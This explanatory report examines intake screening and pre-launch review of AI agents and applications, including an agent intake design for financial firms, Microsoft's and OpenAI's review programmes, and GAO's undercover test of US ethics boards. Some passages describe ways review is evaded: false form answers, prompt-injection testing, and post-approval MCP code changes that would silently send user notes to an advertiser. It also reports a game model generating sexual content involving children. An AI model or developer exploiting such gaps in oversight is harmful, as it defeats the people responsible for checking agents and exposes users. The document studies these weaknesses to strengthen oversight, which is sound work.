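# Screening proposed uses of AI agents before they are built

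## What screening at intake is and how its success could be measured

Intake screening is how an organisation checks a proposed AI agent before anyone builds it. Someone who wants an agent describes it on a form, and the organisation uses the answers to decide whether the project may go ahead and how much review it gets first. The aim is to save expert attention for the proposals that need it. A bank's lawyers and security staff can't study every assistant that an employee would like to have, so screening should pass most proposals quickly and hold back a few. It is surprisingly hard to check whether screening holds back the right ones.

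In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that uses tools with some independence to take actions such as sending email, running code or changing records. There is no generally agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes between an agent's *action-space*, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, and its *autonomy*, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A coding agent that is allowed to read every file but not change any has a small action-space, even if nobody checks its steps.

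A use case is the described purpose of a proposed agent, together with its users, data, tools and setting. Screening judges use cases rather than technologies, because the same summarising agent raises little concern if an employee uses it on her own notes but serious concern if it reads customers' bank records and mails the customers its summaries.

### One request, from form to record

The agent-intake project, an open design for financial firms that use Microsoft's office software, describes the whole screening procedure in unusual detail. Its project page, *Agent Intake*, labels it a preview version, so it is good evidence of how a careful designer thinks screening should work, but not of how often screening works.

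To illustrate the actual intake steps, suppose an analyst at a brokerage wants an agent that drafts her weekly status report from her notes. The form lists her as the requester and fills in her name, department, job title and country from the company directory. It also enters her manager as the sponsor, the person who will be accountable for the agent. She then enters the agent's name and type, the business outcome, one or two sentences on what the agent will do, and who will use it.

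Next come the gating questions, whose answers change the review path. Besides the one about users, the Express-path *Intake questions* include six about risk. Will the agent:

- start financial transactions or move money?
- deal directly with customers or other outsiders?
- act without a human reviewing each action?
- process customers' nonpublic personal information?
- process material nonpublic information, such as news of a merger before the market has it?
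- move data across national or regional boundaries?

She can answer Yes, No or Not sure. According to the *Classification rules reference*, the software counts Not sure as a Yes. This seems right, because a requester who doesn't know whether her agent will touch customer data shouldn't benefit from not knowing. Last, she ticks a box to confirm that the request is accurate to the best of her knowledge.

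She answered No to six questions and "Just me" to "Who will use it?", which put her in the lowest risk tier (the tier sets the amount of review) and on the Express path. If she changes only the "Who will use it?" answer, "My team" or "My department" moves her to Standard, and "Anyone in the firm" or "External users" moves her to Full. The design's target times and the question counts in the *Intake question catalog overview* rise quickly from one path to the next.

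| | Express | Standard | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared users | Just me | Team or department | Whole firm or outsiders |
| Risk tier | 3 (lowest) | 2 | 1 (highest) |
| Questions to answer | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Who must approve | Sponsor | Sponsor and 2 of 3 reviewers | Sponsor and 3 of 5 reviewers |
| Target time | Minutes to submit, then up to 3 business days | 3–5 business days | 2–4 weeks |

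The Standard reviewers come from information security, privacy and compliance. The extra Standard-path *Intake questions* cover which groups will get the agent, which data sources and outside services it will use, where it can send its output, and how someone will sample that output after launch. Full review adds people from legal and from model risk management, the team that validates a bank's models. The Full-path *Intake questions* include which actions need human approval, whether the agent can place orders or write to regulated records, and who holds the kill switch, since approval cannot proceed unless someone does.

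An Express sponsor gets a card in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, and approves or denies the request with one click. Reviewers on the longer paths can also approve with conditions. The software automatically denies two kinds of request: those where the requester and sponsor are the same person, and those that would send data to a country other than the requester's when neither the privacy team nor the firm's policy has allowed it. A requester who is denied may appeal with corrected answers, usually once, and the new request stays linked to the old one. Without that link, a requester could work out which "Yes" led to the denial and change it to "No" in a fresh request.

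According to the *Maker Quick Start*, after approval the system saves the answers, the sponsor's confirmation and the time in a record that nobody can edit and that the firm keeps for seven years. It also gives the agent its own identity in the company directory. The analyst may start building only after these steps. Monitoring software later compares the live agent with the approved users, data sources and conditions.

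The screening depends almost entirely on what the requester enters. The directory confirms her identity, but she reports the audience, the data and the six answers herself. Her description of what the agent will do is there for the sponsor to read and doesn't affect the route. She could write that the agent emails quotes to clients, answer No to the question about customers, and stay on Express unless her manager noticed the contradiction before approving the request. The *Maker guide* includes among common mistakes choosing "Just me" when planning to share the agent with a team, and answering No in the hope of a faster route. People have a reason to do this, since the fast route takes a few days and a slower one can take up to a month.

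Honest requesters can go wrong too, because small differences in wording change the right answer. The autonomy question on the Express form is whether the agent can act without a human reviewing each action. In the *Maker guide*, it is whether the agent can act without a human checkpoint or routine monitoring. An agent whose work a supervisor samples once a month gets a Yes on the form and arguably a No in the guide. The routing rules also conflict. The *Intake questions* put an agent that moves money on the Full path whoever uses it, but the *Classification rules reference* puts the same agent on the Standard path if its only user is the requester and at most one other risk question gets a Yes (the questions on inside information and cross-border data have separate rules). A firm would presumably find and fix this conflict in a preview version before relying on it, but honest answers on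 the form can't correct it.

### A corporate programme and a national framework

Microsoft has run a live programme of this sort, Sensitive Uses, since 2019. Under the criteria in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), staff must refer a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities in a consequential way, for instance by setting priorities for access to healthcare;
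- cause significant physical or psychological injury; or
- restrict or undermine people's human rights.

Microsoft's criteria are broader than the agent-intake questions because they include the words "or misuse", while the questions concern what the requester expects the agent to do. The criteria are Microsoft's own. Laws such as the EU AI Act have separate risk categories, which the company tries to include in the same process.

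Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older case in which a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three for review. The reviewers declined the traffic stops because they judged the technology too immature for a setting where a wrong match could lead to a wrongful arrest. They supported a trial of the two prison uses, with human control, staff training, and an agreement that the customer would come back before going further. The decisions depended on the use, since the customer and the technology were the same. However, the review began only because an employee recognised the request as sensitive, so the process would miss sensitive requests that nobody recognised.

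The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, roughly a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases concerned agents or related kinds of autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. In the same period Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader pre-release review. For that review, employees now answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software routes them to the matching requirements. Fact-based questions are probably better than asking people how risky their project is, because a product manager knows whether an agent can send email but can only give an opinion on whether it is "high-risk", and she has an interest in the answer.

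Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars inside a user's work account, to Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities. As part of the review, the developers tested how well the agent resisted hidden instructions in the material it reads. They also made it ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original instruction. Microsoft then released it to a limited programme in March 2026 and generally in June.

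These figures measure activity. Microsoft doesn't say how many Sensitive Uses cases it refused, or estimate how many dangerous ones staff never referred. Submissions could rise because projects are riskier, staff are better trained or there are more projects, and the reason can't be determined from the totals.

Singapore's framework guides organisations that deploy AI agents. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, the digital ministry, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA released version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

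Before deployment, IMDA wants an organisation to start by judging whether the use case suits an agent, since fixed-rule software does some jobs better. IMDA says the severity of a failure depends on the tolerance for error in that line of work, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood of a failure depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to untrusted content, and how much control an outside supplier leaves to the organisation.

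These steps resemble a good intake form, but IMDA also asks for limits on the agent: the fewest tools and the least data that the task needs, permissions no wider than those of the person it acts for, and a way to take it offline. It prefers limits enforced by access controls to instructions in the agent's prompt. The organisation then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk, and repeatedly tests the agent on whole workflows in realistic conditions. The limits matter for screening because they reduce the harm that can follow from a bad description. For example, an agent without write access to a database can't damage it, whatever the requester wrote on the form.

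One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of internal IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar tickets, 60% of the total, on its own. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and people handle the last 10%, including security changes. The drug company MSD instead grades its agents by five levels of agency and sends those at the higher levels to architecture review.

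### Three ways a description goes wrong

Misdescription is a description that does not match the real use, whether through deceit, error or ignorance. Scope creep is the growth of a use beyond what the reviewers approved, in purpose, users, data, tools or permissions. Capability drift is a change in what an agent can do while its approved description stays the same, usually because someone has replaced the model the agent runs on.

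Screening at intake can catch a form that misdescribes the proposed use, but not changes made later. If the analyst shares her status-report agent with forty colleagues in its third month, her answers may no longer describe how it is used, even though they were true when she gave them. Organisations therefore also need rules for repeat review.

### Why misses are hard to see

A miss is a dangerous use case that screening clears or places in too low a tier. An organisation can have many misses without knowing it. For example, a hypothetical firm receives 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are dangerous. Screening flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 harmless ones.

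| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Cleared | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This is a decent screen. It catches 80% of the dangerous proposals, but only 14% of the proposals it flags are really dangerous. The firm will find out about the false alarms because its reviewers study every flagged proposal. It can't calculate the 80% figure, though, without knowing that there were 20 dangerous proposals in total, and four of those are among the 886 that nobody looked at closely.

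The obvious remedy is to audit some of the cleared pile. Say the firm draws 50 cleared proposals at random. The chance that all four dangerous ones fall outside the sample is

836/886 × 835/885 × 834/884 × 833/883 ≈ 0.79,

so the audit has about a 21% chance of including any of them. For an even chance the firm would have to audit 141 proposals, and for a 95% chance 467, which is more than half the pile and rather defeats the purpose of screening.

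A clean audit is therefore only weak evidence that the screen works. Even if 50 of the cleared proposals were dangerous, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. In that case, the screen would have caught 16 of the 66 dangerous proposals, or less than a quarter.

All this assumes that the auditor can recognize a dangerous proposal. If she only rereads the form, a misdescribed agent will look as harmless as it did the first time. She has to examine the agent's permissions, users and logs. The Dayos audits are closer to this. Every two weeks, a reviewer goes through a sample of what the agent did on the tickets it handles alone, along with its logged reasoning.

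Approval rates don't measure how well screening works. The firm above approves 88.6% of proposals without further review. It would approve the same share if it dropped the form and picked 114 proposals for review at random, but it would then catch, on average, about two of the 20 dangerous ones.

A quarter without an incident is weak evidence that the screen works, because it is likely even with a bad screen. Suppose (again, this number is made up) that each dangerous agent that slips through has a 2.5% chance per quarter of causing harm that somebody notices. With four of them in use, the firm has about a 90% chance of a quarter without an incident. With the 18 that the lottery would let through, it still has about a 63% chance. A year without an incident is better evidence, since the chance is 67% with four agents and 16% with 18, but only if people notice the harm and trace it back to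 the agent. Waiting that long also means the firm could use a screen no better than a lottery for a year before finding out.

Approval rates and short incident-free periods are poor measures of how well a screen works. A tester can measure this more directly by submitting proposals known to be dangerous, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many get through. This gives a rough estimate of the share of dangerous proposals the screen catches. If it stops 16 of 20 planted proposals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of danger the tester thought to include.

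## OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications before launch, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI required outside developers to pass a safety review before they launched products that used its language model GPT-3. It then abolished the review, partly because reviewers had approved the great majority of applications, which is a weak reason by itself. OpenAI also argued that monitoring what products do works better than reading about them beforehand. This is a stronger argument, though the company has published little evidence for it.

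OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to the model and get text back. The same model could write quiz questions or a thousand fake product reviews, so OpenAI had to judge each application separately.

### What developers submitted and what reviewers weighed

The review covered every live application. According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter of a 2021 guide for developers, OpenAI considered an application live once more than five people received its output, even if they all worked for the developer's company or were private testers. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently.

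To get approval, a developer filled in OpenAI's request form. Besides contact details and a LinkedIn profile, it called for:

- a description in no more than five lines, and the main use case;
- a video of up to two minutes per feature, with the application running on several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate;
- the longest input a user could enter and the longest output the application would return;
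- the intended users; and
- the safeguards, such as rate limits, content filters or a person who checks the output.

OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

This review came later in development than the intake screening in the previous section, because a developer needed a working application before she could film it. The video was better evidence than a ticked box because it showed reviewers how the application handled a bad input. But the developer chose that input, and presumably chose one that her product handled well.

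In 2020 OpenAI told developers that its reviewers considered whether the company supported the use case, how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Open-endedness mattered a great deal, because a spammer can easily use a product that lets anyone type any prompt and get large amounts of text back. A bot that answers questions only from a file its developer wrote is much harder to abuse. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* builds such a bot as its worked example and places it in the class that OpenAI's guidelines labelled "almost-always approvable". Developers of more open-ended products could make approval more likely by restricting access, keeping the model to one topic or limiting the length of its output.

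Reviewers didn't expect much technical detail. In the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer, jkane, asked how much to write, and a member of staff answered that a high-level summary should be fine. The same employee said that the main purpose was safety, and that reviewers tried to send feedback with a refusal so that the developer could amend the product. Another developer in the thread had noticed a possible gap in the rules. OpenAI limited applications that summarised text from users, but a user could perhaps get much the same summary by uploading a document and querying it. The wording was as unclear as on the brokerage's form, so a dishonest developer could choose whether to count the document as user input.

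### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had designed its guidelines and detection tools mainly with misleading political content and malware in mind, but it also found people producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

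An intake form has the same weakness, because its gating questions cover only the dangers its designers thought of. Someone who wanted to use GPT-3 to advertise a worthless supplement could truthfully have said that the product had nothing to do with elections or malware.

As a standard safeguard, OpenAI also capped the length of text an application could generate. It worried about long misleading articles because people running earlier influence campaigns had written them by hand. It then piloted longer output with a small number of customers and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, which it could not have learned by reading application forms more carefully. It came to suspect that short posts were the bigger risk, since they can amplify misleading content that already exists. Every applicant had reported a maximum output length on the form, but reviewers had probably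 learned less from it than they thought.

OpenAI didn't say how many of the "hundreds of actors" had an approved application, how many were still experimenting before launch, or how many were using someone else's product, so the figure doesn't show how many the review missed.

AI Dungeon, a better-documented case, was a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup. Players typed what their character did, and the model continued the story. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), Latitude moved the game to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted it in marketing materials and exempted it from the content filters that most customers had to use. In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were getting the game to generate sexual stories about children. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time, evidently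 described the same case in a later essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He recalled that the model sometimes started such scenes itself, and that OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate.

From AI Dungeon's early months, when it still ran on an older model, players had complained online that it wrote children into sexual scenes. Anyone who had read those complaints before July 2020 would have known about the problem, but a five-line description of a fantasy adventure game would not have revealed it. Wired doesn't report whether AI Dungeon went through the production review, so this may not have been a failure by the reviewers. The case does support monitoring, because OpenAI had publicised the game for months and learned of the problem only when it looked at the traffic.

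### How the review ended

OpenAI dismantled the review in stages. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for GPT-3, when tens of thousands of developers were already using the platform, but kept the review before launch (OpenAI, 2021). According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), from 25 October 2022 developers still submitted their applications but could launch without waiting for approval, provided they followed the rules. From 9 November they no longer had to register applications, and OpenAI would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. In its notice, preserved in the forum post *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company predicted that the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

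In March 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that better automated monitoring had let it drop pre-launch review within the previous six months. A spokesperson gave a second reason in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*: reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". OpenAI now monitored applications' traffic and investigated suspicious applications. TechCrunch noted that this also saved staff time and let the company take on more customers while it was under pressure to turn a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft.

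Developers had mixed feelings about the change. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system, although its form gave a review time of two business days. Another liked the speed of the new process but was wary of spending months on a product, launching it and only then learning that they had misunderstood the rules. Monitoring doesn't give honest developers a ruling before launch, as the review had.

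### What the approval rate is worth

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous applications reviewers missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's reviewers approved 95% of 1,000 applications, and that 45 of the 50 they refused were dangerous. They would have missed five dangerous applications if the pool contained 50, but 255 if it contained 300, which means they would have caught 90% in the first case and 15% in the second. OpenAI published neither its actual approval rate nor a count of approved applications that later proved dangerous, and such a count is hard to get for any screening process.

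The approval rate doesn't show that the review was useless, either. Reviewers sent feedback with refusals, so a developer might add a filter after a refusal and be approved on the second attempt. If OpenAI counted applications by their final outcome, it would have recorded this one as approved even though the review had made it safer. Developers could also read the guidelines before they applied, and a review that deterred every bad applicant would have a 100% approval rate. Someone planning a tweet generator, for example, had little reason to apply after OpenAI explicitly ruled them out in February 2021.

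The best arguments for the review are deterrence and what OpenAI learned from it. Applicants had to identify themselves, try their product on a bad input and risk a permanent ban if they launched without permission, which would put off a casual spammer. OpenAI got a steady supply of descriptions of what people wanted to build, and its 2022 account includes the review of use cases among the processes that helped it keep track of how people used its models. OpenAI also revised its guidelines repeatedly in 2021 and 2022, and reviewers' experience of real applications presumably helped. The size of these benefits is unknown because OpenAI didn't measure them publicly.

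OpenAI could have compared applications launched with approval before 25 October 2022 with those launched without it afterwards, by counting how many in each group its monitors later shut down. Monitoring was improving over the same months, which would have made the comparison less reliable, but the result would still have been far more informative than the approval rate.

Monitoring can catch problems that a review before launch misses. Reviewers have to rely largely on what a developer tells them, while monitoring shows what the application does, including uses the developer never intended. However, monitoring detects a problem only after it has happened. That is tolerable for spam, because a single message does little harm and OpenAI can cut the sender off after the first thousand. It is less suitable for an AI agent that can move money or delete records, because the agent's first bad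 action may do serious harm.

After the review ended, OpenAI's own catalogues also contained products that broke its rules. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) examined plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT call outside services. In June 2023 it found that one, PlaylistAI, asked users for money, which OpenAI prohibited at the time. The plugin's description openly mentioned the payment. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) simply searched OpenAI's store of custom chatbots for "girlfriend" and found several that violated its ban on romantic companions. These violations are mostly minor, but the method is worth copying because it takes almost no effort for an organisation to search its approved agents for things its policy forbids.

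### Advance review returns for ChatGPT apps

In December 2025 OpenAI brought back review before launch, this time for apps that run inside ChatGPT and can act for the user, for instance by ordering groceries. OpenAI invited submissions in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Each app is a set of tools on an MCP server, which the developer runs and ChatGPT contacts through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI now treats these apps as part of "plugins" and lists them in a directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

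Developers submit much more than they did in 2020. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires them to verify their identity, upload the package, connect their server and supply a video. If the app needs a login, they also provide a test account with sample data. They must also submit exactly eight test cases, five with requests the app should carry out and three with requests it should not, such as asking a note-taking app to transfer $100.

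OpenAI's software also scans the server. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the scan copies each tool's name, description, input and output formats, and three labels. In these labels, the developer declares whether the tool only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet. A tool that sends email can't carry the read-only label. If a tool is labelled as able to make changes, the developer can't override that label by calling the tool "functionally read-only" in the written justification; she has to correct the label on the server and scan again. The labels serve as gating questions and, like the analyst's answers at the brokerage, start out as self-reported claims, but reviewers can run the tool and reject the app if its behaviour doesn't match.

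The process was slow, at least at first. One developer reported in the spring 2026 forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps* that they couldn't release a simple bug fix for an app that had been live for over two months. Another had waited almost two months to fix a fault in the user interface. The delays were partly because OpenAI locked each published version. Its support staff explained in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission* that even small changes, including changes to the software behind the app, needed a new draft and a new review.

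Little of the wait seems to have gone into testing. Developers in *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?* saw in their own records that somebody had tried the app within a day or two of submission. One then saw no more activity for five or six weeks, until the decision arrived. Rejections often did not identify the faulty tool, according to complaints in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, so developers had to guess, resubmit and wait again.

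An OpenAI employee apologised and explained that the company had deliberately slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle the volume. Waits of more than a week were now supposed to be unusual. That summer another developer reported in *ChatGPT App Review Pending for 6+ Weeks, Is This Normal?* that an app had been in review since 11 June. One developer got an update through in about eight days, and satisfied developers rarely post on support forums, so these threads don't show the typical wait. But app makers also told Bloomberg that approval was slow, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

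Delays like these harm safety as well as business. A developer in the spring thread was holding off on small improvements for fear of another 90-day wait. If every change triggers a full review, the fix for a security hole has to wait in the same queue as other changes while the faulty version stays live.

OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. It first exempted changes to widgets, the panels that an app displays in a conversation (*Widget updates no longer require an update submission*). That summer, though, the developer jbrodriguez still needed a new review after rewording a single tool description (*How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*). By November 2026, OpenAI was scanning published servers daily. New tools reach users once they pass automated checks. When a developer changes a tool, the old definition stays in force until the new one passes, and deleted tools disappear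 at the next scan. Only changes to the rest of the package, such as the app's listing or its bundled instructions, still need a new review.

The daily scan compares what the server declares about its tools. OpenAI keeps a copy of those declarations but not of the code behind them, and code changes take effect as soon as the developer deploys them. A developer could win approval for a tool that searches a user's notes, then alter the code so that it also sends the notes to an advertiser. If the description, formats and labels stayed the same, the scan would not detect the change.

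## The undercover test of US research ethics boards

In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, sent a dangerous fake proposal to three boards that review medical research. It had invented a company, a researcher and a surgical gel, and it asked for permission to test the gel on women. One board approved unanimously. The other two raised so many objections that GAO gave up, although neither noticed that the company didn't exist.

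### What a board decides, and from what

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve much US research on people before it starts, including federally funded studies and trials of products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, GAO's testimony to Congress on the test, set out the rules of the time. A board needed at least five members, among them a scientist and a nonscientist, and nobody with a conflict of interest could take part. Before approving a study, it had to find that:

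- the researchers had minimised the risks to participants;
- the remaining risks were reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge;
- the researchers would get each participant's informed consent; and
- participants' privacy and data had adequate protection.

A board can approve a study, refuse it or demand changes. It also rules on later changes to approved research, which became an issue in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit.

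These judgements are harder than anything on the brokerage's intake form, but the board also bases them on what the applicant sends. That includes the protocol (the plan of the study), the consent form, any earlier test results, and the researcher's CV and medical licence. Most boards belong to universities and hospitals and review the work of colleagues. GAO tested independent boards, which are private companies that review other organisations' research for a fee and may never meet the applicant.

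### The invented gel

Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators named their company Device Med-Systems and their gel Adhesiabloc. The company's office was a mailbox. The researcher, "Jonathan Kruger", had a forged CV and a forged Virginia medical licence. The licence alone should have raised suspicion. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), a congresswoman pointed out that it was dated 1990 and that Virginia makes doctors renew every two years.

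The protocol was alarming too. At the end of an operation, the surgeon would leave the room and somebody else would put a litre of gel into the patient's abdomen to stop her tissues from sticking together as they healed. A second operation 20 weeks later would show whether it had worked. The active ingredient made up 2.5% of the gel, and the protocol didn't identify the other 97.5%. It mentioned animal tests but gave no results. The gel also matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in the FDA's public guidance.

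GAO falsely told one of the boards, Coast IRB, that FDA had already cleared the gel for sale because it was substantially equivalent to a product on the market. The claim worked like a false answer to a gating question. Coast's minutes show that its board took the clearance as evidence that the gel needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. One of Coast's doctors asked whether the claim was accurate, but nobody looked it up, and he told his colleagues by email that a lack of FDA approval wouldn't change his recommendation.

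FDA's Joanne Less told the hearing that a trial of such a risky device would also have needed FDA's permission. But that safeguard starts only when the company applies to FDA. A company claiming to have clearance already would appear to have no reason to apply, so the same false claim could have got GAO past both the ethics board and FDA.

### Opposite verdicts

Coast's board conditionally approved the trial on 30 October 2008, asking only for a simpler consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet, and on 6 November the board approved the trial by seven votes to none. The board's chair later told congressional staff that she had relied on the main reviewer's recommendation and hadn't read the full protocol.

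The other two boards, Fox and Argus, reacted very differently.

| | Coast | Fox | Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved unanimously | Staff refused to send it to the board | Board rejected it unanimously |
| Opinion of the gel or protocol | "probably very safe" | "awful" | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
| Main requests | Simpler consent form | Results of the animal tests | Surgical diagram, manufacturer, hospitals, staff |
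| Questioned the CV or licence | No | No | No |

GAO could have begun the study with Coast's approval despite the two refusals, since applicants didn't have to tell one board that another had turned them down. FDA considered requiring this disclosure in 2002 but dropped the idea in 2006, having seen little evidence that applicants shopped around. Coast openly welcomed the practice, sending GAO a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, that invited customers to compare it with other boards.

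An applicant can get past even a good screen by applying to several boards. If each board has an 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous protocol, and the boards decide independently, an applicant who tries three has a 49% chance of at least one approval. The agent-intake project reduces this risk within a single firm by linking a new request to the one that was denied.

### Coast's reply

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that GAO had "perpetrated an extensive fraud against my company". He said that nobody had ever sent Coast a fraudulent study before, and that the regulations didn't require Coast to verify licences or clearance numbers. He also presented a toxicology report, finished the previous day, which found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose.

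Dueber had a point about the forgeries, which fooled all three boards. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, the head of another independent board, thought it would have been a stretch for any board to uncover such an elaborate scheme, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. But the forgeries don't explain the approval. A board that believed every word of the application still had no animal results and didn't know what 97.5% of the gel was. The toxicology report couldn't identify those ingredients, because GAO had never chosen them.

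The forgeries were also easy to expose once somebody tried. After the committee asked Coast for its records in February 2009, a team there needed three or four hours to establish that the company, the phone numbers and the licence were false. Coast withdrew its approval on 6 March and added these checks to its procedures. The FDA later found that Coast had broken several rules and had failed to review the study robustly. Coast announced in April that it would close.

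Coast's voting record suggests that the problem went beyond this one protocol. Documents it gave the committee showed that it had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Dueber disputed the total, saying that Coast had approved more studies and that later audits had reversed some approvals. The near-total lack of dissent is more worrying than the approval rate. Seven people judging hundreds of trials independently would surely have disagreed more than once, so most of them were probably following the main reviewer, as the chair did with the gel.

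### Which checks exposed the application

Fox and Argus stopped the application by asking for things that a real company would have had. Fox wanted the results of the animal tests and noted that there was no evidence of quality control for sterility. Argus wanted the diagram on which the researcher would record the incisions. It also asked who made the gel, where the operations would take place, whether the surgeons had agreed to the protocol, and who would take the tissue samples. Kutz said that fabricating the answers would have taken a lot of time and research, and more technical expertise than the investigators had. They withdrew the protocol. They had faked the credentials much more easily, using information from the internet and ordinary commercial software and materials.

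The two boards therefore recognized that the proposal was dangerous without detecting the lie. This is encouraging for screening, because reviewers can stop a bad proposal even when they don't know they are being deceived. But the boards succeeded because the proposal was obviously bad. Someone who hid a dangerous plan behind a sensible, well-documented one might have got past all three boards.

Asking applicants for documents probably also protects boards less now than it did in 2008, because a language model can write a plausible report of an animal study in minutes and help an applicant answer a specialist's questions by email. Reviewers are safer if they get the evidence from someone other than the applicant, such as the laboratory that ran the tests, the state medical board or FDA's database. Kutz noted that GAO dealt with the boards entirely by email and fax, and that a phone call,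 a meeting or a site visit would have revealed the investigators' ignorance.

For an AI agent, independent evidence is often easier to get. To find out whether an agent will be able to send email, a reviewer can check the permissions the requester has applied for instead of relying on a ticked box. A security specialist can ask what the agent should do when an incoming message contains instructions. A requester who has thought about the risks will have an answer, and the question will make any other requester start thinking about them.

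### The board run by a dog

GAO also invented an IRB, Maryland Hause, whose president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the board through an online form. The made-up details GAO gave HHS included the names April Phuls and Timothy Wittless and the town of Chetesville, Arizona.

HHS then approved an "assurance" for the fake device company. An assurance is a promise to follow the rules on human research, which an organisation must make before HHS can fund its research on people. The application named Maryland Hause as the board that would review the company's studies. HHS was supposed to consider whether that board was adequate, but it had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. They checked that applications were complete and met minimum standards, but not that the information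 in them was true.

Jerry Menikoff, who directed the responsible office, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), told the hearing that the register was like a phone book and that being listed in it was not an endorsement. The register was deliberately simple because the department's inspector general had recommended a basic one in 1998. Menikoff also argued that the experts who vet grant applications would have caught the fake company before it received federal money. This is plausible, but GAO didn't test it.

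Others took the register more seriously than HHS did. GAO advertised Maryland Hause as "HHS approved" and put the assurance number on the device company's website. One of the boards that rejected the gel said the number had made the company look credible. Five real companies enquired about Maryland Hause's services, and a sixth sent it a protocol and asked it to approve another clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. The sixth company's research coordinator said it had chosen Maryland Hause for its low price and quick turnaround, but GAO declined the work.

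Records of AI agents could mislead people in the same way. A colleague who finds an approved agent in the brokerage's directory might assume someone checked the requester's answers, when a sponsor may only have clicked a button.

### Do boards agree with each other?

One approval from three boards doesn't establish how often boards fail. GAO chose boards with light paperwork, used a single protocol, and seems to have given the false clearance only to Coast, so the three didn't judge quite the same application. Even if GAO had picked the three boards at random, one failure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Dueber reasonably asked why GAO hadn't tried 40 or 50 boards. With 17 approvals from 50 random boards, the range would have narrowed to roughly 21–49%. The test does show that a failure this bad could happen at an established company, as Coast was listed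 on more than 70 assurances from real researchers.

Better evidence on whether boards agree comes from research that was nearly harmless. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* reports that seven institutions submitted identical protocols for a study of medical education, the WISE Trial, to their IRBs. One board gave it full review, four gave it expedited review, which is lighter, and two exempted it. Only seven of the 21 pairs of boards agreed. Dyrbye and colleagues had a similar experience when they sent one proposal to six medical schools.

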